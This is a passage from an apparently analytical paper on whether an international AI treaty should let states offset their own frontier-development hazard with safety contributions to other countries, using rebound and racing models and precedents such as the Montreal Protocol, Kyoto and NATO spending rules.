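This test compares A's conduct with the moralized baseline of what A should have done, whereas additionality compares it with what A would have done without the credit. A state that refuses to do its duty until it receives a credit would pass a test of additionality, because the credit changed its behaviour, but it would fail the moral test.

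John and colleagues point out that under consequentialism, the view that only results matter, someone who flies and donates could usually do better by donating without flying. Likewise, A could do better by publishing its tool and leaving its frontier development as it is. John and colleagues note an exception under a version of consequentialism that takes people's future choices as given. If the donor would not donate without flying first, doing both may be better than doing neither. The other parties to a treaty could face this choice if A refused to share its tool without a credit. They might be right to grant the credit, as a family may be right to pay a ransom, without accepting that A was entitled to it.

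### Irreversible harm and people who never agreed

The timing of an offset matters much more for AI than for the climate. Someone who drives today and pays for trees that grow later leaves extra carbon dioxide in the air for a while, and *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (Mintz-Woo 2024) suggests that such delays can increase risk. Barry and Cullity calculate that the effect is small. On Broome's figures, a lifetime of emissions without offsets shortens other people's lives by about six months in total. Because the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, offsetting it a year late leaves about a thousandth of that harm, or roughly four hours.

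A one-year delay would leave a much larger share of the hazard from AI without an offset. Suppose a state adds 0.45 points of hazard a year for three years, but its contribution, of equal size, begins only in the second year. A third of the added hazard then has no offset, compared with a thousandth for the carbon dioxide. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the contribution comes too late to help those killed. A treaty that accounted for this would grant credit only after the contribution had begun to work.

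A catastrophe that killed most people would also rule out compensation, because few victims would be alive to receive it. A company that finds its carbon offsets cancelled only half the emissions it thought they had can buy more next year, but a state that overestimated its contribution to AI safety might discover this only through the catastrophe, when it would be too late to correct the mistake.

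*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) argues that a true offset does not require the agreement of everyone put at risk, so a state might not need it either. In one example, a machine is about to give an innocent person an electric shock, and the shock is more painful the more weight there is on a scale. A bystander who wants to swap a red weight for a blue one puts the red weight on the scale and takes off a blue one of equal weight. Deigan thinks this is permissible even if the victim objects, because it makes the shock no worse. A surgeon, by contrast, may not amputate someone's right leg to save the left one without permission.

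In Deigan's example, the bystander knows exactly what each weight does, whereas a state that offsets AI risk can only estimate the effects of its actions. People abroad bear the danger that the estimate is wrong, while most of the profits from the new development go to others. Their agreement therefore matters much more than the victim's does in the example. Governments that join a treaty can accept this danger on behalf of their citizens, but not for countries outside the treaty or for people not yet born.

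If the catastrophe would affect the whole world, everyone would at least share both the benefit of a contribution and the added danger, as the people on Meg's river do. Smaller disasters are more like Greg's case. For example, A might earn a credit for helping C protect its hospitals, then use it to develop a model that criminals turn against B's power grid.

### Donations from people who build AI

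People worried about AI risk have debated a similar question about individuals. In an online discussion that appears to date from 2026, one participant proposed that employees of frontier companies pledge part of their pay to safety causes, to make up for the danger their work creates. The participant roughly estimated that the world spends 1,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safer, and that a universal 10% pledge could bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. The ratio would fall that far only if salaries made up all of the spending on capability. If they made up a fifth, with the rest going to chips and electricity, the ratio would be about 50 to 1.

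Another participant guessed that the right donation was around 100% of an employee's salary, though the amount would vary greatly between people. The participant thought that a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capability does harm, but that money buys safety so inefficiently that most of this advantage disappears.

*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a LessWrong post, defends offsetting on a smaller scale, by individual customers. It argues that people who contribute to a harm often do nothing about it, so an offset is an improvement, and that calculating one makes them notice the harm. The post also gives a common objection, that people with money to do good should spend it wherever it does the most good, even if that is unrelated to the harm they caused.

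Critics of the employee pledge objected to treating the matter as economic. One compared it to a legal system that let people offset murder. The proposer answered that few people think work on AI capability is comparable to murder, and that governments already charge companies for pollution and noise. Others replied that no donation could make up for building something that ends the world, and that some harms have no meaningful price. This is another form of the dilemma of John and colleagues. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether work at a frontier company is more like a noisy factory or Marvin's fire.

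Another criticism was that such donations may rely on the same belief as the donor's work. Someone may work at a frontier company because they believe the best way to make AI safe is to build it carefully. If they donate to organisations that share this belief and it is wrong, both their work and their donations will have failed. The critic thought an offset could still make sense if the donor chose causes that guard against the harm their own work might do.

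States could make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a state's approach to alignment is sound. If it is, the state's new development adds 0.2 points of hazard, and the alignment research it shares removes 0.8 points elsewhere. If the approach is unsound, the development adds 1 point and the research removes nothing. On average, the state adds 0.44 points and removes 0.56, so it appears to have earned its credit, but there is a 30% chance that it has made the world more dangerous by 1 point.

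Suppose the state instead pays for something that doesn't depend on its approach to alignment, such as equipment that lets inspectors confirm that a dangerous system has been shut down. Suppose also that this removes 0.5 points whether that approach works or fails. The average reduction is slightly smaller than for the alignment research, but if the approach fails, the world is only half a point more dangerous. An assessor who looked only at averages would give more credit to the alignment research.

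## How credits change what states do

Credits affect what states do in two opposite ways. They reward states for safety work that benefits other countries, work that states otherwise underfund. But safety work also makes frontier development less dangerous, so states may develop faster. This effect, known as risk compensation or rebound, can occur even if the treaty permits no extra development.

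### A model of the rebound

Suppose a state chooses a level of frontier development, h, between 0 (none) and 1 (as much as it would want if there were no danger). The benefit is h − h²/2, so each further step brings less than the one before. The expected loss is gh, where g is the risk per unit of development. The state maximises

h − h²/2 − gh

A little more development brings a benefit of 1 − h and a harm of g. The state stops developing when the two are equal, at h = 1 − g, where the total risk is g(1 − g).

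| Risk per unit (g) | Development chosen (h) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Cutting g from 0.8 to 0.5 makes each unit of development safer, but the state then develops two and a half times as much, so total risk rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Total risk falls below its starting level only if g drops below 0.2. When g is 0.1, the state is already developing nearly as much as it could ever want, so further cuts in g would add little development, and total risk is 0.09.

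The state gains from each of these cuts. Its net benefit, (1 − g)²/2, rises from 0.02 to 0.125 when g falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Other countries bear the extra risk without sharing that benefit.

The same response can turn a contribution into a harm. Suppose A gives B a tool that lowers B's g from 0.8 to 0.5. An assessor who assumes B will keep its development at 0.2 expects B's risk to fall from 0.16 to 0.10, and credits A with a reduction of 0.06. But B raises its development to 0.5, so its risk rises by 0.09 to 0.25, even though the tool works and B has adopted it.

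If a treaty held B's development at 0.2, B's risk would fall to 0.10, as the assessor expected. Safety contributions therefore reduce risk more when development is limited, so a credit that loosens the limit makes the contribution less useful.

### Paying for safety directly

A treaty could reward safety work with money instead of permission. Suppose the state can lower g from 0.8 by an amount a, at a cost of a², and receives a credit of c for each unit. It now maximises

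h − h²/2 − (0.8 − a)h − a² + ca

The solution is a = 0.2 + c and h = 0.4 + c. The state does some safety work even without a credit, because its own development puts it in danger. A credit raises its safety work and its development by the same amount.

| Credit (c) | Risk per unit | Development | Total risk | Total risk if development cannot exceed 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
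| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Without a limit on development, a small credit slightly increases the risk, and only a credit above 0.2 reduces it. With a limit of 0.4, any credit reduces the risk. In the last row, the risk is lower without a limit, because a state that develops more has more reason to make its work safe. However, that credit comes to 0.35, or 70% of the largest benefit the state could get from development, and the model's assumption that safety work can remove nearly all of the danger is generous.

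A direct credit is thus most likely to help where something else limits development, or where the credit leads to a very large improvement in safety. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends similar incentives within the United States, such as tax credits and government purchasing, partly because they "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". This makes them easier to pass into law, but leaves companies free to respond to better safety by speeding up development.

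Money without conditions is riskier still, because the recipient can spend it on developing AI faster. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, reports that a modest subsidy for one competitor's computing power can make the world less safe. It suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, although the researchers had not yet modelled one.

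### When rivals are racing

Competition gives states and companies another reason to use safety gains to develop AI faster. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose catastrophic risks. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) links this change to the race between AI companies. Formal models of such races differ on the size and even the direction of the rebound.

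Gan finds a partial rebound among three competing laboratories in one country. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. If other countries responded to state A's safety tool in the same way, A's contribution in the earlier example would shrink from 0.45 percentage points to about 0.32.

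Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. If the laboratories in the model devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they race harder and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. With the same safety effort and a shared limit on capability research, the chance falls to 4%. These figures depend on an assumed starting risk of 75% and on each laboratory choosing one research share and keeping to it, but they illustrate that safety work can achieve much more when capability research is limited.

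The rebound can also exceed the original gain, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show for two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait until it knows more. In their main example, one state is ahead and deploying a weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of deploying the most capable version:

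- Below about 17%, both states deploy their most capable versions at every stage.
- Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and the states deploy their most capable versions only if they draw level.
- Above 20%, the leader waits too, and the states deploy weaker versions if they draw level.

Research that lowered this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop waiting, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they can reduce the danger substantially, or that they should work on making the weaker version safer.

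The result assumes that each state knows how advanced the other is, that a disaster is worse for both than losing the race, and that a state that waits long enough can master the technology completely, though it also holds in a version without a perfectly safe final stage. It applies to states still cautious enough to wait. But if the states are such bitter enemies that they would deploy their most capable versions anyway, making those versions safer reduces the risk.

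Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives an example in which the rebound cancels the gain exactly. Several rivals decide how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions give a rival a better chance of winning, but a catastrophe happens if anyone goes past a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Let x be the looseness of the rivals' restrictions and γ the risk that each unit of looseness adds. In the safest equilibrium (an outcome that no rival could improve on by acting alone), the chance of catastrophe is

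γx = 1 ÷ [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

Here N is the number of rivals, π is how much winning is worth to the most reckless rival, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. With two rivals, π = 0.1 and α = 3, the chance is 6.7%. Halving γ does not change this, because γ does not appear on the right-hand side. The rivals respond by loosening their restrictions twice as much. A third rival lowers the chance slightly, to 6.1%, because a small advantage is then less likely to decide the winner. With two rivals and α = 30, the chance is 42%.

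Polborn assumes that restraint's only drawback for a rival is a lower chance of winning, and that the least restrained technology alone determines the danger, as in the weakest-link rule. Rewarding a careful state would then reduce the danger only if it changed the most reckless state's choice. The exact cancellation also requires that the risk be linear and that the rivals still have restrictions to loosen. Once they have removed every restriction, a lower γ does reduce the risk.

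### When safety progress encourages restraint

Some safety progress may slow a race down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop AI while a safety threshold rises at its own steady speed. There is no danger as long as neither company passes the threshold, and both can avoid passing it by advancing at the same speed as it rises. The faster the threshold rises, the less growth a company gives up by staying below it.

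With the profit figures from Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace and they race if the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development. If it rises at 90% of the maximum speed, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not. But if the hazard above the threshold then falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the companies return to racing because going too fast is less dangerous.

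This suggests that alignment research may encourage restraint if it raises the threshold by letting developers build more capable systems safely, while a defence that only softens the consequences of moving too fast may encourage racing. Real developers would find it harder to cooperate than the companies in the model, which know exactly where the threshold is, cannot affect how fast it rises, and can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new AI systems for longer makes a safe pace harder to sustain, so tools that reveal what rivals are building could also help developers keep to one.

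However, information about rivals can also make states less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that must give up some performance to make a technology safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead. Openness is usually safer than secrecy in this model, except when even a small lead almost guarantees victory. Shared evaluations that reveal how close two countries are could therefore make them more or less careful. The model treats each state's basic capability as fixed and has each state choose its safety effort only once, so it cannot show how states would respond to repeated evaluations.

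Work by Emery-Xu and colleagues also supports the case for credits. In their basic model, only the winner's safety effort affects the risk. When the loser's effort counts equally, each state relies partly on the other, and bitter rivals that do not know their own capabilities may choose as little as 55% as much safety as in the basic model. Credits are meant to overcome this free-riding, which an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), compares to the problem of cutting carbon emissions.

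### Permission to continue

A credit that raises a state's development limit is useful only to a state that wants to exceed that limit. In the rebound model, a state with a g of 0.8 chooses a development level of 0.2, so it would gain nothing from raising a limit of 0.3. Such credits would mainly attract the states most eager to keep developing.

Few states could use credits to offset frontier development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. For a rich country, a safety programme might be excellent and still be a cheap way to buy permission for that expansion. If a programme costing $1 billion a year were enough to earn permission, it would add only about 0.15% to the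 cost.

A country without a frontier industry would be in the opposite position. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has already supplied testing software to other governments, and a smaller country could do similar work for a treaty. If that country had no gross hazard and lowered foreign hazard by 0.2 percentage points, it would earn a credit of 0.2 points but have nothing to subtract it from. It could benefit only if the treaty let states trade credits. The buyers would probably be frontier states, so the country would earn income by letting them create a hazard that its own people would also face.

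Other rewards would better suit countries that never intended to train a frontier model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Those discoveries could include medical or energy technology, which a country could use without training a frontier model.

Permission for the leader might also make its rivals more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player game in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but raised a player's own risk of a setback. Falling behind led players to take more risks, but they risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about governments facing a shared catastrophe. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* finds that a sufficiently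 large advantage for the leader can make a race safer by removing the pressure to compete. Stafford and colleagues' model helps explain the difference, because in it a rival that is far behind gives up, while a hostile rival that still has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble.

### Contributions as signals

A defender of credits can reply that contributions also reveal a state's intentions. A government that spends heavily on other countries' safety gives its rivals some reason to believe that it does not want a reckless race. This trust could be valuable because, in Stafford and colleagues' model, reducing hostility between the two states never raises the risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium, whereas improving the technology's safety sometimes does.

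More generous credits make safety contributions less informative about a state's intent, because a contribution is a convincing signal only if an insincere state would not find it worth making. Suppose a sincere state, which cares about global safety, would lose 4 units on balance by funding a programme, while an insincere state, which wants only to win the race, would lose 10. If being trusted is worth 7 units to either, only the sincere state will fund the programme, and its rivals can infer that it is sincere. If the treaty adds a credit worth 5 units, the insincere state's loss falls to 5, so it will fund the programme too, and rivals can no longer tell the two apart.

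Some contributions would still be evidence of a state's intentions even if they earned credit, because they would set back a state planning to break the treaty much more than one planning to comply. For example, a state that develops inspection equipment and lets foreign inspectors use it in its own laboratories gives up the ability to race in secret. Publishing alignment research is a weaker signal, since a state can do it while its companies continue frontier development at full speed.

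A sincere government may still misjudge the systems its companies are building. Evidence of its sincerity is therefore a reason to trust its promises, but it doesn't justify letting the government create more danger.

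## Ways to write credits into an agreement

An agreement could credit contributions in at least five ways, of which only the first three let a state create more hazard at home. Under full netting, each point of hazard that a state removes abroad cancels one point of its own. Discounted netting requires more than one point abroad for each point at home, and capped netting credits contributions in full up to a maximum. Separate accounts limit a state's gross hazard and independently require it to contribute, and contributing more than required does not raise the limit. The fifth rule also keeps the limit fixed, but contributions reduce what a state pays into a common fund.

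State A from the additive example has a gross hazard of 1.4% a year after adopting its own safety tool, and sharing the tool removes 0.45 points from B and C. Suppose the treaty limits each state to 1.2%. The table uses a two-for-one discount and a cap of one tenth of the limit, or 0.12 points. The last two columns show the highest hazard A would be allowed, and the global sum if A reached that level while B and C used the tool and developed no faster.

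| Rule | A's counted hazard | Does A comply? | Highest gross hazard open to A | Global sum at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full netting | 0.95% | Yes | 1.65% | 2.70% |
| Two-for-one discount | 1.175% | Yes | 1.425% | 2.475% |
| Cap of 0.12 points | 1.28% | No | 1.32% | 2.37% |
| Separate accounts | 1.40% | No | 1.20% | 2.25% |
| Financial credit only | 1.40% | No | 1.20% | 2.25% |

If A had met the limit and shared nothing, the sum would also have been 2.70%. Full netting therefore lets A use up the whole benefit its tool gives other countries, while the discount preserves half of that benefit and the cap preserves nearly three quarters.

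The rules differ more when assessors make mistakes. Suppose the tool removes only 0.15 points abroad, a third of the estimate. If A uses its full allowance, the sum is 3.00% under full netting, which is 0.30 points worse than if A had shared nothing. The sum is 2.775% with the discount, which is still slightly worse than if A had shared nothing, and 2.67% with the cap, which is slightly better. It is 2.55% under either rule that keeps the limit fixed.

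A two-for-one discount prevents over-crediting only if the true contribution is at least half the estimate. If AI credits were as inflated as the carbon credits Probst and colleagues reviewed, they would need a discount of more than six to one. At six to one, A's credit would shrink to 0.075 points and A would no longer comply.

A cap limits the damage even when a contribution is worthless, because no state can add more than 0.12 points. It is also easier to administer than the two-for-one discount. Under the discount, A complies if assessors put its contribution at 0.41 points and fails if they put it at 0.39, a difference nobody could measure. Under the cap, they need only establish that the contribution is at least 0.12 points. But ten states with worthless credits could still add 1.2 points between them, and the cap gives A no reason to contribute more than 0.12 points.

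### A limit and a separate duty

Keeping safety contributions and limits on hazard in separate accounts avoids the hardest calculation, which is how much hazard a given amount of safety work should permit. The treaty can state the duty to contribute in units that auditors can check, such as computing power spent on published research or the number of foreign developers a state helps to maintain a tool. If auditors overestimate this work, the world gets less safety than expected, but no state gains a right to create more danger.

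The AI Futures Project's plan for American developers comes close to this design. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes the plan as combining a monthly ceiling on risk with minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. A developer would have to meet all of these requirements, so extra safety research would not raise the ceiling, but it could help the developer stay under it by reducing the developer's own risk.

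A safety duty measured in computing power also slows frontier development if the laboratory takes that power from research on more capable models, but not if it takes it from customers. In Gan's model, customers lose less when the power comes from capability research, provided that this research uses more than about 64% of the laboratory's computing power. According to one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so by Gan's reckoning its customers would lose less if the power came from capability research. A treaty could therefore require states to take the safety share from capability research, which would also slow frontier development.

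Gan finds that a laboratory should usually do more of its customer-funded safety research early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come. The same reasoning favours a duty that is heaviest in a treaty's first years, provided the knowledge still applies to later models.

The main objection to separate accounts is that A might refuse to join. It would have to cut its hazard by 0.2 points and share its tool, with no relief in return. Suppose that outside the treaty A would stay at 1.4% and share nothing, leaving a global sum of 2.90%. Suppose also that A would certainly accept capped netting, which gives a sum of at most 2.37%. Separate accounts then give a lower expected sum only if the chance that A accepts them is above about 82%. Negotiators who doubted this could offer a small capped credit to get A to join. But they would have to judge whether A was bluffing,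 and other states would learn that holding out brings concessions.

### Permits that reward safer development

A different way to reward safety is to make safer development cheaper. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits to use it. Independent evaluations would help set a multiplier for each developer:

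permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

Suppose a developer has 100 permits. With a multiplier of 1, it can use 100 units of computing power. If evaluators judge its safeguards strong and lower the multiplier to 0.6, a 100-unit run needs only 60 permits. The developer can sell the other 40, or use all 100 permits for a run of about 167 units. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

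This rewards a developer only for safety in its own work, unlike a credit for reducing risk elsewhere. If the developer gives its safeguards to a rival, the rival's multiplier falls and the rival needs fewer permits. The developer's multiplier stays the same, and the developer faces a competitor that can train larger models. In a treaty between states, the multiplier would be a way of estimating gross hazard. A's tool would lower A's multiplier, but A would get no credit for the 0.45 points the tool removes elsewhere.

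The multiplier must still be accurate. If the safeguards reduce the danger per unit only to 0.8 of its earlier level, the run of 167 units creates as much danger as 133 units without the safeguards, although the developer holds only 100 permits. Christoph acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs.

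Christoph would spend part of the money from permit auctions on audits, evaluation and public safety goods in countries that lack them. Developers would pay for this work through the price of permits but receive no extra permits for it, so the arrangement resembles separate accounts. A regulator could issue extra permits to developers who help other countries, but these would be offsets, and Christoph lists "questionable offsets" among the problems of carbon markets.

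### Drafts built on fixed limits

The most detailed treaty drafts leave states little room to offset frontier development with safety contributions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval.

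Under the draft, a technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These exceptions could allow supervised runs that the ban would otherwise prohibit. Unlike a credit, an exception would cover only a particular activity that the body judged safe, so a state could not earn the right to train a more capable general model by running useful evaluations.

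Some safety research might violate the draft treaty. The draft restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose training methods or make compliance harder to verify, and it forbids states to fund, publish or share anything in the banned category. It has no general exception for safety research. A training method that made models better behaved and much more capable could therefore earn credit under a netting treaty, while this draft could prohibit states from publishing it.

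Scher and colleagues also argue that defensive technology could not justify continued development, because they expect some attacks to be far cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, they think attackers may have an advantage until defenders catch up. The restrictions could end once the danger had passed, and one possible condition for ending them is that the alignment field has years of proven success. Safety research would then help to loosen the limits for all parties at once, as it would under the relaxation condition that Finke examines.

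An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It requires every party to pay a share of the new agency's budget, on a scale derived from the United Nations' own. Governments may also contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and interpretability, but the budget article does not deduct these contributions from the compulsory payment, so they do not earn even a financial credit.

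*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a more permissive design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a computing threshold, a state would have to pause a model's development unless national AI safety institutes were convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk. A's help to B and C would not affect the institutes' decision, because it does not make A's own model safer.

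Scholefield and colleagues deliberately leave out of their recommendations any credit for safety research and any exemption for an international research institute. Several proposals they review would let a joint international laboratory build models considered too dangerous for anyone else to build, and one of these laboratories would also do alignment research. To bring more countries in, they prefer to offer access to trade and a share of AI's benefits, which would not loosen the safety test for any model.

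Scholefield and colleagues found that the drafts propose thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range that is far larger than the change any modest credit would make. A credit measured in operations could also gain value over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued, a credit for extra computation would be worth three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two, even though the contribution behind it had not grown. Such credits would therefore need to shrink each year.

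*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, July 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, pairs duties concerning risk with access to AI. Binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to systems above a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Shared testing methods and incident reports would be voluntary, and national governments would decide everything else.

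In return, countries with advanced AI would treat open models as public goods, help other countries adapt them, and share regional computing centres. Stauffacher compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. Many poorer countries think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so Stauffacher wants access to be funded and to begin early. The two sets of duties belong to one bargain, but the paper does not propose letting a state exceed the risk limit by providing more access. Such a trade would be especially unwise because open models and computing centres can spread dangerous capabilities as well as benefits.

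### What earlier agreements let states count

The clearest precedent for crediting help to other countries is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer parties pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. Under Article 10 of the protocol, a country may count direct help to another country as part of its payment. The help must relate strictly to compliance with the protocol, provide additional resources and meet agreed extra costs. The fund's terms of reference limit this credit to 20% of what the country owes.

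Suppose A owes $500 million a year to a similar fund for AI safety and spends $300 million helping developers in B and C to install and maintain its tool. It could count $100 million of this toward what it owes and pay the remaining $400 million. It would still have to reduce its gross hazard from 1.4% to 1.2%. Most of the money owed would stay under common control, which would partly address the Venice scientists' concern for the independence of safety research. Spending on A's own laboratories would not qualify, however useful it was.

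The Kyoto Protocol allowed countries to count emission reductions made abroad towards their own limits, which makes it the closest precedent for netting. Article 17 required emissions trading to be "supplemental to domestic actions", and Article 6 applied the same condition to credits from joint projects between richer countries. The parties later agreed that domestic action should be a significant part of each country's effort, but they set no general percentage. A government could therefore rely heavily on foreign reductions and still argue that it had met the condition.

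An AI treaty could set a numerical cap on credits based on this principle, but the allowances would depend on how the cap is defined. Suppose at least half of any required reduction had to come from a state's own laboratories. State A needs to cut 0.2 percentage points, so it could cover 0.1 with credits. A more dangerous state with a gross hazard of 2.0% would need to cut 0.8 points and could cover 0.4, so this cap gives the largest allowance to the state furthest over the limit. A cap of one tenth of the limit would give both states 0.12 points.

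NATO's members adopted a rule for military budgets that limits how far one kind of spending can substitute for another. In their Hague summit declaration (NATO, 2025), they promised to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% must go to core defence under an agreed definition. Up to 1.5% may go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure, defending computer networks and preparing civilians for emergencies. A country that spent 3% on core defence and 2.5% on related purposes would spend 5.5% in total, but only 4.5% would count, so it would miss both the overall target and the core target.

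This structure would suit a duty to contribute to AI safety. A treaty could require a minimum amount of work with verifiable benefits, such as maintaining tools that foreign developers use, and count a smaller amount of broader resilience spending towards the total. NATO also counts direct contributions to the defence of Ukraine, a non-member. An AI treaty could likewise count help to countries outside it, where the least safe developers may be.

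The NATO rule's weakness is its vague definition of related spending. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* criticises the alliance for giving no detail beyond general categories, although 1.5% of members' combined GDP is about $825 billion. Another Atlantic Council paper expected the 2026 summit in Ankara to define what was eligible. In July, the Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2026) noted that NATO's official figures still left out progress on this part of the pledge. If an agreement defined "AI safety" as loosely, governments could relabel work they already fund, from ordinary software security to data centres for civil servants.

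### Who would judge the claims

A state should not set the value of the credits it claims, but an AI treaty may have few neutral judges. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that makes its main decisions by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If the council also judged credits, the two most likely claimants would judge each other. They might block each other's valid claims or agree to approve each other's weak ones. The version on the book's website has a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority vote, which would make such a deal harder to arrange.

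Scholefield and colleagues give the main technical decisions to national AI safety institutes, which have the expertise but belong to the governments that would benefit. Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the computing threshold at fixed intervals. The panel could also review the methods for estimating contributions, though it would need much more access to companies to check individual claims.

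An agreement on credits could divide the work between a committee and the parties, as the Montreal Protocol does. According to UNEP's rules for the protocol's fund, an Executive Committee, on which richer and developing countries have balanced representation, assesses every year whether direct help meets the criteria. When the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision requires two thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group of countries.

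In an AI treaty, the two groups could be states with frontier developers and states without them. If 10 frontier states and 40 others voted, approving a credit would take at least 34 votes, including at least 6 from frontier states and 21 from the others. This would prevent the frontier states from approving credits for one another on their own, and the other states from imposing a decision that most frontier states rejected.

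Before any vote, technical assessors from countries with no stake in the claim could publish a range of estimates for the contribution, and the treaty could use the lower end. B and C should confirm that their developers use the tool, since they know this better than A does. But A could press them to exaggerate, especially if they depend on A for chips or aid, so inspectors would also need to check a sample of developers. The parties could also review credits each year and withdraw a credit if the tool stops working on new models.

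### Matching the rule to the risk

Netting makes sense only for hazards that add up, and even then a discount or a cap is better than full netting. A discount suits contributions that assessors have measured often enough to know how much states usually overstate them. Until then, a cap is safer because it limits the loss from any single mistake.

Under the weakest-link rule, netting can do harm even when everyone's figures are correct. A's 1.4% is also the global hazard under this rule, so if the treaty gives A full credit for helping B and C and A uses it, the global hazard rises to 1.65%. A fixed limit on every state addresses this kind of danger directly. For model theft, the limit could be a minimum security standard, and the separate duty could require richer states to help the least secure country meet it.

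Financial credits suit best-shot research, where the result depends on the most successful single effort. If A has the strongest programme, other states may gain more by supporting it than by running weaker copies. The treaty could let A count part of its spending on published results as payment to the common fund. This would go further than the Montreal rule because it would include work in A's own laboratories. A limit such as 20% would leave money for other approaches in case A's fails.

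It would be hard to apply a single netting rule to a treaty that covered accidents, theft and shared research. With separate accounts, the parties could set a limit for each danger and direct contributions where they would help most, without deciding how many points for one danger were worth a point for another.
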